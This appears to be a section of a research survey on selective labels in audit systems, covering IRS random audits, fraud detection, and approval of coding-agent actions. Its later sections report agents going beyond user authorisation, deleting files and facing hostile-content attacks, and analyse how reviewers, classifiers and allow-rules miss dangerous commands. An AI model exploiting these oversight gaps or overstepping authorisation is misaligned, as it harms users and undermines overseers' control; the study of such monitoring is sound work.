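The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs a National Research Program to estimate how much tax people fail to report. The IRS draws a stratified random sample, dividing taxpayers into groups by income and claimed credits and selecting returns at random within each group. Examiners check the selected returns almost line by line.

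The first round covered about 47,000 returns for tax year 2001, according to *Tax Administration*, a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The previous detailed study dated from the late 1980s, so the IRS had been using compliance data more than a decade old.

Later rounds were smaller. The IRS selected 71,878 returns for the programme from 2010 to 2014, about 14,400 a year, or roughly one return in 10,000. For 2014, it also carried out 780,627 audits for ordinary enforcement, about one return in 190.

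The IRS also uses the random audits to train the Discriminant Function System (DIF), a model that scores returns for some of the enforcement programmes. According to Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, the IRS does not use the results of enforcement audits to estimate this model. The returns DIF selects therefore never become its training data. Because this prevents a feedback loop rather than breaking an existing one, it does not show how large the drift would otherwise have been.

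An agency that trains its model only on random audits discards most of the labels it pays for. When Henderson and colleagues tested selection rules on past data, models that also learned from non-random audits did better.

#### What random labels left unfair

A model trained on random audits can still treat groups very differently. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods and checked the method against North Carolina voter records.

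Most of the gap was among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Because enforcement records have selective labels, the researchers used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing 1.45% of claimants, the share the IRS actually audited.

| Rule for choosing claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
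| Most unreported tax, if known in advance | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most unreported tax, as predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, if known in advance | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, as predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The gap reverses when the rule targets unreported tax of every kind. Among claimants, the largest amounts come from people who hide business income, who are disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits more often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, an error more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The last row resembles the actual IRS pattern, although the simulated model learned only from random audits.

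Much of the disparity therefore came from the decision to look for one kind of error. An agency can use random labels to estimate how common each error is, but not to decide which errors deserve its attention. Prediction also widens the gap, from 1.1 to nearly 1.8 percentage points in the last two rows. Elzayn and colleagues think this may be because the available data, such as proxies for who has custody of a child, are less informative for Black taxpayers. More random audits of the same kind would not add the missing information.

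Changing the target to total unreported tax would raise the share of audited claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and the same number of audits would cost about ten times as much. Auditing one of these claimants costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, whom it can usually check by post. The audits would also recover more, since the average unreported tax per audited return would be $10,164 under the predicted-tax rule, compared with $5,952 under the predicted-credit rule.

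The simulations show that an agency can remove selective labels from its training data and still have a large disparity. They are not evidence of a feedback loop, because they select from a single pool of random audits and do not retrain the model on its own choices.

#### Combining the search for revenue with the estimate

Random audits recover little money, because more than half of them find almost nothing. Henderson and colleagues asked whether a single set of audits could both raise revenue and estimate how much tax goes unreported nationally. They ran a simulation that treated the returns randomly audited from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. In each simulated year, a selection rule could choose up to 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit. The first two years of audits were random. After that, the rule was retrained on the audit results, which arrived after a delay, and used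 to choose the next returns.

The replay is unusual because it repeatedly retrains the rule on selected labels from real people, while the researchers also know the outcomes of the returns the rule did not select.

| Selection rule | Revenue found | Bias of the national estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted revenue | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
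| The same, with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The greedy rule in the top row did well at finding money, as Bastani and colleagues' theory of varied cases would suggest. Henderson and colleagues found that it still audited many returns similar to those in a random sample, because its predictions were noisy and the mix of returns changed from year to year. It also started with 1,200 random audits and made a fixed number of checks each year, whereas an operator who can raise the review threshold can make fewer.

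But the greedy rule gave a poor estimate of the whole population. Choosing one audit in ten at random reduced the estimate's bias from 16.4% to 6.1%. It also lowered revenue by about 5%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

Adaptive bin sampling, which the researchers designed, removes nearly all the bias. It works in four steps.

1. A model predicts how much unreported tax an audit of each return would find.
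2. A formula turns the predictions into scores. One setting of the formula makes the scores nearly equal, and another makes the riskiest returns stand out.
3. The method sorts returns with similar scores into bins, picks a bin with a probability proportional to its average score, and then picks a return from that bin at random.
4. Since every return had a known chance of selection, inverse-probability weights give an unbiased estimate.

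An agency can also set a minimum probability for each bin, similar to the floor on audit rates in the theory of random audits. This minimum reduces the large weights on returns from rarely chosen bins.

The best rule depends on what the estimate is for. If bias and spread are combined into one typical error, the rule with 10% random audits is off by about 10% and adaptive bin sampling by about 25%. This calculation is not in the paper, and it favours the first rule, which is biased, only for a single year's figure, because the noise averages out over many years. Henderson and colleagues also stress that agencies often need an estimate that is guaranteed to be unbiased. The rule with 10% random audits can give one only by ignoring its other 540 audits, and the estimate then varies by 37%.

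The replay is a limited test of feedback because its figures summarise several rounds of retraining together. They show that selected labels produced a bias, but not whether the bias grew from round to round. The replay also leaves out how real taxpayers react to being audited.

#### What random audits cost

The Columbian's *IRS offers a lesson in government efficiency* reports on a study that estimated the average in-person audit takes just under 30 hours of work and costs $5,900. If a random audit costs about the same, 14,400 a year would cost about $85 million. The actual cost may well be higher, because random audits cover nearly the whole return while ordinary ones concentrate on a few issues.

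The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), the IRS office that represents taxpayers' interests, objects that random audits make "guinea pigs" of even fully compliant people, who lose time, pay for representation and worry about the result. Rechecking an AI agent's file edit puts no such burden on the agent's user, so objections to random tax audits don't fully apply to other review policies.

Audits recover some of their cost. The study reported in The Columbian found that households paid more tax for at least 14 years after an audit. In *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*, Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) used random audits to estimate that each dollar spent on individual audits brings in three dollars directly and between five and twenty more through its effect on taxpayers in general. The wide range shows that the size of the indirect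 effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, audits change the behaviour they measure, and a model trained on last year's audits partly reflects how taxpayers behaved before they became more careful.

#### The programme today

The random sample had been shrinking for some years when Henderson and colleagues wrote, and they report pressure to cut it further. The IRS set out to redesign the programme for tax year 2019 and has since worked on adding AI models to it. GAO concluded in *Tax Gap* that the IRS could document that work better. Federal law gives the sample some protection because agencies must estimate improper payments, which in effect obliges the IRS to keep auditing some Earned Income Tax Credit returns at random.

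The IRS as a whole has since lost many of its examiners. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that its examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. The IRS started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025, and its division for small businesses and the self-employed opened no new examinations from March to September of that year, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026).

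These figures cover all enforcement and do not show how many random audits continued. But random audits take a lot of labour and find little money, so they are an obvious thing to cut when an agency is short of examiners. The damage from cutting them would appear slowly. DIF would keep ranking returns using older data, and the IRS would have less information to detect that the ranking was out of date.

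### Insurers and customs offices

Insurers usually investigate the claims that look most suspicious. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that this can teach them the wrong signs of fraud, and proposes choosing claims at random instead, with probabilities proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. Suppose ten claims arrive, one with a predicted chance of 50% and nine with 5% each, and the insurer can investigate one. The usual rule always picks the 50% claim. The proposed rule picks it 53% of the time and each of the others about 5% of the time, so every claim has some chance of getting a label.

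The rule needs no separate audit budget, but it explores least where the model is most confident. A claim with a predicted chance of 0.1% would almost never be selected, even if the prediction were badly wrong. The paper also points out that comparing such rules fairly on real claims would require a sample that investigators chose at random.

*GraphFC* (2023) describes a similar selection process in customs, where the office ranks shipments by predicted chance of fraud and predicted revenue, then inspects those at the top. The uninspected shipments vastly outnumber the inspected ones. Their declared contents and prices can help a model recognise similar shipments, but cannot replace random inspections.

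### Splitting a catalogue as well as its users

An online service can run the kind of experiment that Los Angeles did not, because it can keep each group's data separate as well as the decisions made for each group. An ordinary trial shows some users extra unfamiliar items and compares those users with others. But if the items prove popular, the system trains on the users' responses and recommends the items to everyone. The comparison group then benefits too, so the measured difference is small no matter how valuable the new data are.

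*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes a Google design that deals with this by randomly dividing the items as well as the users. Users in the exploration group receive exploratory recommendations only from their own part of the catalogue. What the system learns there cannot leak into the comparison group's part, so the experimenters can count how many items find an audience in each.

To give each video as many exploratory views as full deployment would, the experiment must match the share of the catalogue explored to the share of users exploring it. Suppose full deployment would give every new video 100 exploratory views. If 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, each video would get only 5, perhaps too few for the system to identify a good one. Limiting those users' exploration to 5% of the catalogue would give each video in that part 100 views.

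The experimenters mainly measure how many items receive more than a set number of positive interactions after the exploration, both over seven days and over three months. The longer period matters because an item gains little if it attracts viewers only while the system is promoting it. The experimenters also check that users' experience does not get noticeably worse.

This design can measure what a recommender loses by not exploring, but it can't show that users are better off in the long run. An item can gain an audience by displacing another that people would have enjoyed just as much, and users' tastes can still change in the way Jiang and colleagues modelled even when more items become popular.

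### Which results concern a loop

The amount of randomness in these cases varies enormously, and so does what it costs.

| Case | Left to chance | Cost | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles trial | The map on each of 510 days | 1.5 to 2 hours of an analyst's time per division each day | A comparison of two maps drawn from the same records |
| National Research Program | About 2% of audits | Roughly $85 million a year, plus the burden on taxpayers | National estimates and training data for DIF |
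| Replay of IRS audits | 10% of audits | About 5% of revenue | A reduction in bias from 16.4% to 6.1% |
| Google's design | 5% of users with 5% of items | Views spent on items that may disappoint | A count of items that find an audience |

None of these cases documents a live system in which random checks stopped drift. The replay by Henderson and colleagues comes closest. It repeatedly retrained a model on its own selections, and random audits made the model's population estimates more accurate. The study of racial disparities measured a bias that existed without a feedback loop. The Los Angeles arrest data do not show whether drift occurred.

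The National Research Program is large enough to test directly for a feedback loop. The IRS could randomly split taxpayers into two halves and use a separate selection model for each, one trained on the audits it selects and the other only on random audits. Each half would also have 7,200 random audits a year for measurement. The agency would use these to compare error rates among the returns each model did not select, which make up nearly all returns. If about half of the random audits found an error, a gap of 1.6 percentage points would be enough to rule out chance with 95% confidence, so the agency could see within a few annual updates whether the self-trained model had begun to miss more errors.

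## Approval of coding-agent actions: usage data and experiments

Coding agents need a person's approval before they take some actions on a programmer's computer. Anthropic and OpenAI have published data on these approvals in their products, Claude Code and Codex. Both companies have an interest in showing that fewer approval prompts are safe, because the agents they sell are more useful when they stop less often.

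Users of these products have written rules that exempt commands from human review, and both companies now offer an automatic reviewer that replaces most human approvals. Each change means that humans judge fewer actions. A feedback loop would also require the remaining human verdicts to cause the next reduction in review, and there is much less evidence of that.

### How often users approve

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show a problem. Anthropic suspects that users approve prompts reflexively, partly because they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But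 people can reject a plan because they want a different approach, which is seldom a reason to refuse a single command.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also exempted shell commands from review by writing an allow-rule, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every 5 weeks. Some of the rules allow any shell command. Many more allow any command that runs code in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers almost equivalent because a Python script can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks switched off.

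The growth could occur without anyone becoming more lenient, even though it looks like a drift towards auto-approval. An allow-rule stays in place until the user deletes it, so the share of users with one tends to rise. If 2% of the users without a rule write their first one each week, a share of 49.5% grows by about one percentage point a week, which matches the reported rate. If this explains the growth, it should slow as fewer users remain without a rule.

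Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic interprets this as users steadily gaining trust, but adds that some may just be changing a default they never wanted.

The new and experienced users in this comparison may also be different kinds of people. The comparison covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. Suppose a fifth of new users are this intensive and auto-approve 40% of their sessions from the start, while the rest auto-approve 15%. The average would then be 20% for new users and 40% for those who reach 750 sessions, even if nobody's behavior changed. Following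 the same users over time would show how much of the rise comes from changes in their behavior.

More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often while it works, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next stop. Interruptions could partly substitute for approval, because they can provide labels for actions that nobody reviewed beforehand. However, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give Claude missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of these would show an operator that an auto-approved command had been dangerous.

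Less oversight can also be a reasonable response to an agent that makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### What "don't ask again" does

After a user clicks "don't ask again" for a type of command, the agent runs matching commands without a prompt, and the user stops giving verdicts on them. As with the released bands in the theory of drift, the user learns of a mistake only if the damage becomes visible. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that such choices "silently widen the trusted surface".

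An exemption can rest on even weaker evidence than a run of clean reviews. In a small user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read the prompts carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warned tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

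Allow-rules still differ from automatic retraining. A model retrained on a user's approvals could lower the risk scores of commands the user has never seen, and could lower them further with each update. An allow-rule covers only the commands that match its pattern, and the user can find it in a settings file and delete it. Users also have less reason to add rules as they accumulate, because each rule removes some of the prompts that annoyed them. This tends to slow the addition of new rules, whereas in the threshold model each cut made the next one more likely.

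Retraining can sometimes correct a model's errors, but an allow-rule for Python continues to apply whatever the user later discovers. One broad rule can also remove as many actions from review as a series of smaller cuts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python".

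Some exempted actions cause damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 80 involved auto-approved actions. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. These reports can't show how risky auto-approval is, because users don't file reports about auto-approved actions that do no damage.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. When a user turns it on, the software suspends allow-rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so the classifier reviews commands that those rules would have exempted. Narrow rules still apply, and the broad ones return when the user leaves auto mode.

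### Is any threshold tuned on reviewed actions alone?

A search of company reports and research papers published up to November 2026 found no deployed agent product that sets its review threshold using only the actions people reviewed. The closest documented case is part of the work on auto mode.

Auto mode's classifier is a language model that judges an action in two stages. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reconsiders it with step-by-step reasoning, which removes most of the false alarms. File reads and edits inside the project skip both stages.

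Anthropic tuned the fast filter on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Each had been either denied by an employee or flagged afterwards, so a dangerous action that an employee approved could enter the set only if a later check caught it. The full classifier missed 17% of the 52, or about 9 actions. With so few cases, chance alone could produce that result if the miss rate were anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The true rate could well be higher than 17%, because dangers that people miss may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

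This is tuning on selected labels, but it is not yet a loop, because engineers adjusted the filter by hand, pushed it towards blocking more, and also tested the classifier on 1,000 synthetic cases of data theft. The classifier missed 5.7% of those cases and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. Anthropic does not report whether the calls the classifier allowed were all harmless.

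Such cases may become a more selective sample. Anthropic plans to keep adding to the set, but auto mode is now the default for its own staff, so they see fewer prompts and have fewer chances to deny an action. More of the new examples will have to come from the classifier's own blocks and from damage that somebody notices later. If engineers tuned the classifier only on those examples, its past decisions would shape its future ones. Neither of Anthropic's posts on auto mode suggests that they do this.

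#### Prototypes and proposals

*Hedwig* (2026) describes a research coding agent that retrains automatically. Its regression classifier learns online from a developer's interactions and helps decide when the agent should check in. The classifier could therefore stop receiving verdicts on some kinds of action, as in the models of drift. The agent also has hard constraints that do not depend on the learned guidance, and it can decide to check in on its own. Both features could limit the problem, but whether they are enough would depend on how often they lead to check-ins on actions that the classifier considers safe.

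As future work, *Oversight Has a Capacity* proposes adapting the thresholds to what reviewers approve and reject, learning from dangerous cases that slipped through, and re-evaluating new rules before using them.

An alternative is to collect labels for every threshold under consideration. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), an AI system answers a task, an automatic verifier scores the answer, and the system tries again until an answer passes or it runs out of rounds. The threshold is the passing score, which the method chooses.

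1. It gives each pilot task one of the candidate thresholds, chosen uniformly at random.
2. The system works on the task until an answer passes at that threshold.
3. An expert evaluates the answer that passed.
4. The method selects a rule while limiting the error rate among released answers, with a stated maximum probability of selecting a rule that breaks the limit.

With five thresholds and 1,000 tasks, about 200 tasks run at each threshold. The experts therefore check answers that would normally go out unreviewed, and a lenient threshold gets as fair a test as a strict one. However, the pilot is a single round, and its guarantee covers only tasks like those it included.

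### Testing an automatic reviewer on user-approved requests

Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change. The agent must request permission for any action outside the sandbox. In Auto-review, a second agent, instead of the user, decides whether to approve the request.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Auto-review therefore left three actions for humans to judge, instead of the 720 they would have judged under manual approval.

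In a test of how disruptive it would be, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had already approved. This is a sensible test of convenience, because users would switch off a reviewer that often blocked what they wanted. It provides almost no evidence about safety, because the sample excludes requests that users had rejected, and a reviewer that approved every request would score 100%.

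The reviewer was not necessarily wrong to deny 0.9% of the requests. If 0.5% of the requests were dangerous ones that users had let through, a perfect reviewer would deny those and score 99.5%. An operator who tuned the reviewer to raise this score would train it to repeat users' oversights.

OpenAI tested Auto-review on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few examples of dangerous actions. In cases where the agent goes beyond its instructions, Auto-review denied 90.3% of the actions it should have denied. On another set, covering three kinds of attack through hostile content, it denied 99.3%. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test included further kinds, such as destructive deletions. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the extra misses to cases that were not serious enough to block.

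Synthetic cases have known answers, so they can reveal errors that users would have approved, but they don't show how often such errors occur in real use. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and Auto-review catches 90.3% of those, about one request in 10,000 is dangerous and gets through. If one in 100 is dangerous, about one in 1,000 gets through. OpenAI's two kinds of test can't determine which rate is closer to the truth, but a random audit of approved requests could narrow the range. The company also monitors approval rates, user overrides and frequently flagged commands, and it has people and AI systems search for weaknesses. None of these methods randomly samples the requests Auto-review approves. Actions inside the sandbox don't go through Auto-review at all.

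### Comparing harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, limited to accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions.

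The percentages depend on what the pipeline flags as well as on what the agents do, so manual and auto mode could have very different rates while doing equal harm. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each type, and 63 of each contained serious harm and were flagged. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions in all, the manual rate would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because they ran longer or contained more blocked attempts, the auto-mode rate would be 2.4%.

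Those figures are invented, and nothing in Anthropic's report suggests that the pipeline behaved this way. But the comparison can't rule it out without the numbers of flagged and total sessions in each mode. Both rates leave out harm in unflagged sessions. Users also choose their mode, so the two groups may have given Claude different work.

A random sample of all sessions would avoid the pipeline's selection, though not the differences between users, and it would have to be large. If serious unrequested harm occurs in one session in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 would contain about three cases, and detecting a difference between two modes might take around 100,000 sessions in each. That is too many for human reviewers, but Anthropic already uses a model for the grading. Anthropic would also have to measure how many harmful sessions the model misses.

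### A dangerous command before 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for it and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic ran auto mode on the same commands.

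Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Both stopped 137 commands, the classifier alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped 6, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

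The experiment avoids selective labels because the researchers knew the right answer before anyone decided. A dangerous command that the tester approved counts as a miss, so the 13.6% has a complete denominator. Every tester also received a planted command, whatever risk score the session might have received.

The planted commands may not be typical. They were clearly dangerous, and people may do worse on subtle ones. But testers have less at stake than programmers working with their own files, who may be more careful. The experiment also doesn't show how often real agents propose such commands. It compares the classifier with people clicking through prompts during other work, which is how Anthropic describes typical use. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every command, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure changes.

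#### What such reviewers would report

An approval from such a reviewer is very weak evidence that a command is safe, which is a problem for any policy that learns from approvals. If 100 of 10,000 commands were dangerous, reviewers like these would stop about 14 of the dangerous ones and approve the other 86. Even if they approved every safe command, 0.86% of the approved commands would be dangerous, compared with 1% before review.

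It would also distort a random audit. If 2% of auto-approved actions are errors and reviewers catch 13.6% of them without raising false alarms, the audit reports

2% × 0.136 ≈ 0.27%

An operator with a 0.5% ceiling would conclude that it could review less, although the true rate is four times that. Three hundred clean audits would rule out only error rates above about 7%.

False alarms could hide the problem. If the same reviewers also flagged 2% of the safe actions, the audit would measure a rate of 2.2%, close to the true rate of 2%. But if the true rate doubled to 4%, the measured rate would rise only to 2.5%, and most of the flagged actions would still be false alarms.

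Where the operator already uses a classifier, the table suggests an even lower detection rate. Random audits look only at actions the classifier allowed, and testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands in that group, about 5%. An audit that catches 5% of errors would show a 2% error rate as roughly 0.1%. Testers should have caught about 16 of the commands if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. Auditors who have time set aside and know they are looking for errors should do much better than people interrupted mid-task. These figures are therefore a warning about using ordinary prompts as audits, and a dedicated audit team's detection rate needs to be measured separately.

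#### Longer sessions

Testers caught the planted prompt about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's detection rate did not change. Fatigue or habit may explain the drop, but testers who got through more than 50 prompts may instead have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the planted prompt was random.

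Whatever the cause, the decline could mislead an operator. If the true error rate stayed at 2%, reviewers would report errors in 0.34% of actions early on and 0.10% later. The apparent improvement of about 70% would come entirely from reviewers missing more errors, and a policy that relaxed review when reported errors fell would then send them fewer actions.

### Fatigue and the best amount of review

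As the theory of drift showed, reviewing less can catch more errors when reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this on its 125 actions with a reviewer who catches everything up to a fixed number of reviews, called the capacity. Beyond it, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of the actions, which was the best result at that capacity.

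The single author's labels are a weak basis for conclusions. Three language-model personas given the same actions agreed only moderately. The most relaxed labeled 87 of them safe, while the most cautious labeled 45 safe. The simulated reviewer is an even weaker guide to real people's behavior. Even when simulating exhaustion, it catches 20% of dangerous actions, which is more than Anthropic's testers caught at the start of a session.

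A rough calculation with the testers' figures gives a similar pattern at a much lower level. The calculation is not from any of these papers, and it assumes that detection drops from 17% to 5% after exactly 50 prompts. Suppose a session has 200 actions and uses the better risk score from the theory of drift, which places 76% of the errors in the riskiest quarter. Reviewing only that quarter takes 50 prompts and catches 17% of those errors, or about 13% of the total. Reviewing all 200 actions in the order they arrive catches 17% of the errors in the first 50 and 5% in the other 150, an average of 8%.

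If the score is uninformative, the 50 reviewed actions would contain only a quarter of the errors, so the reviewer would catch about 4% of the total, half as many as with full review. Fewer prompts therefore help only if the operator can choose the right ones to keep. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from its own simulations, in which the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue. In every version of the calculation above, at least 87% of the errors get through, so a better threshold can't make up for reviewers who rarely notice danger.

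### Rules that users write in advance

Letting people set rules before the agent starts can spare them repeated prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned task and 7 went beyond it, for example by reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

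One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 actions automatically and sent the participant the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Design | Participants | Unrequested actions that ran | Approved by the participant | Ran automatically |
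|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 96 | 0 |
| Model screens first | 44 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 142 | 0 |
| User-written rules | 35 | 148 of 245 (60%) | 133 | 15 |

After adjustment, participants with their own rules blocked unrequested actions at a rate 20 percentage points lower than those asked to approve every action. Their rate was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Assignment was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone. In the original randomised sample, which had only 16 people in that group, the gaps were slightly larger.

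Auto-approval explains little of this. Participants in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The other groups approved 40% and 46%. These rates are not directly comparable, because participants who chose "never" for a category were not asked about it. The table counts all 7 actions for every participant, whichever rule applied, and the rules group still did worst, though the study can't show why.

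Participants who had to review every action stopped 60% of the unrequested ones, whereas participants in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The first group saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and had no other task. They also blocked about 6% of the actions that the task required. How well people detect errors evidently varies widely with what the prompt says and what else they are doing, so an operator can't rely on a rate measured on another product.

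Before they began, participants in the study also said which actions the assistant should never take. They were later asked to approve one of those actions on 56 occasions, and they approved it 24 times. A policy that learned from those approvals would record the actions as acceptable, and after enough approvals it might stop asking.
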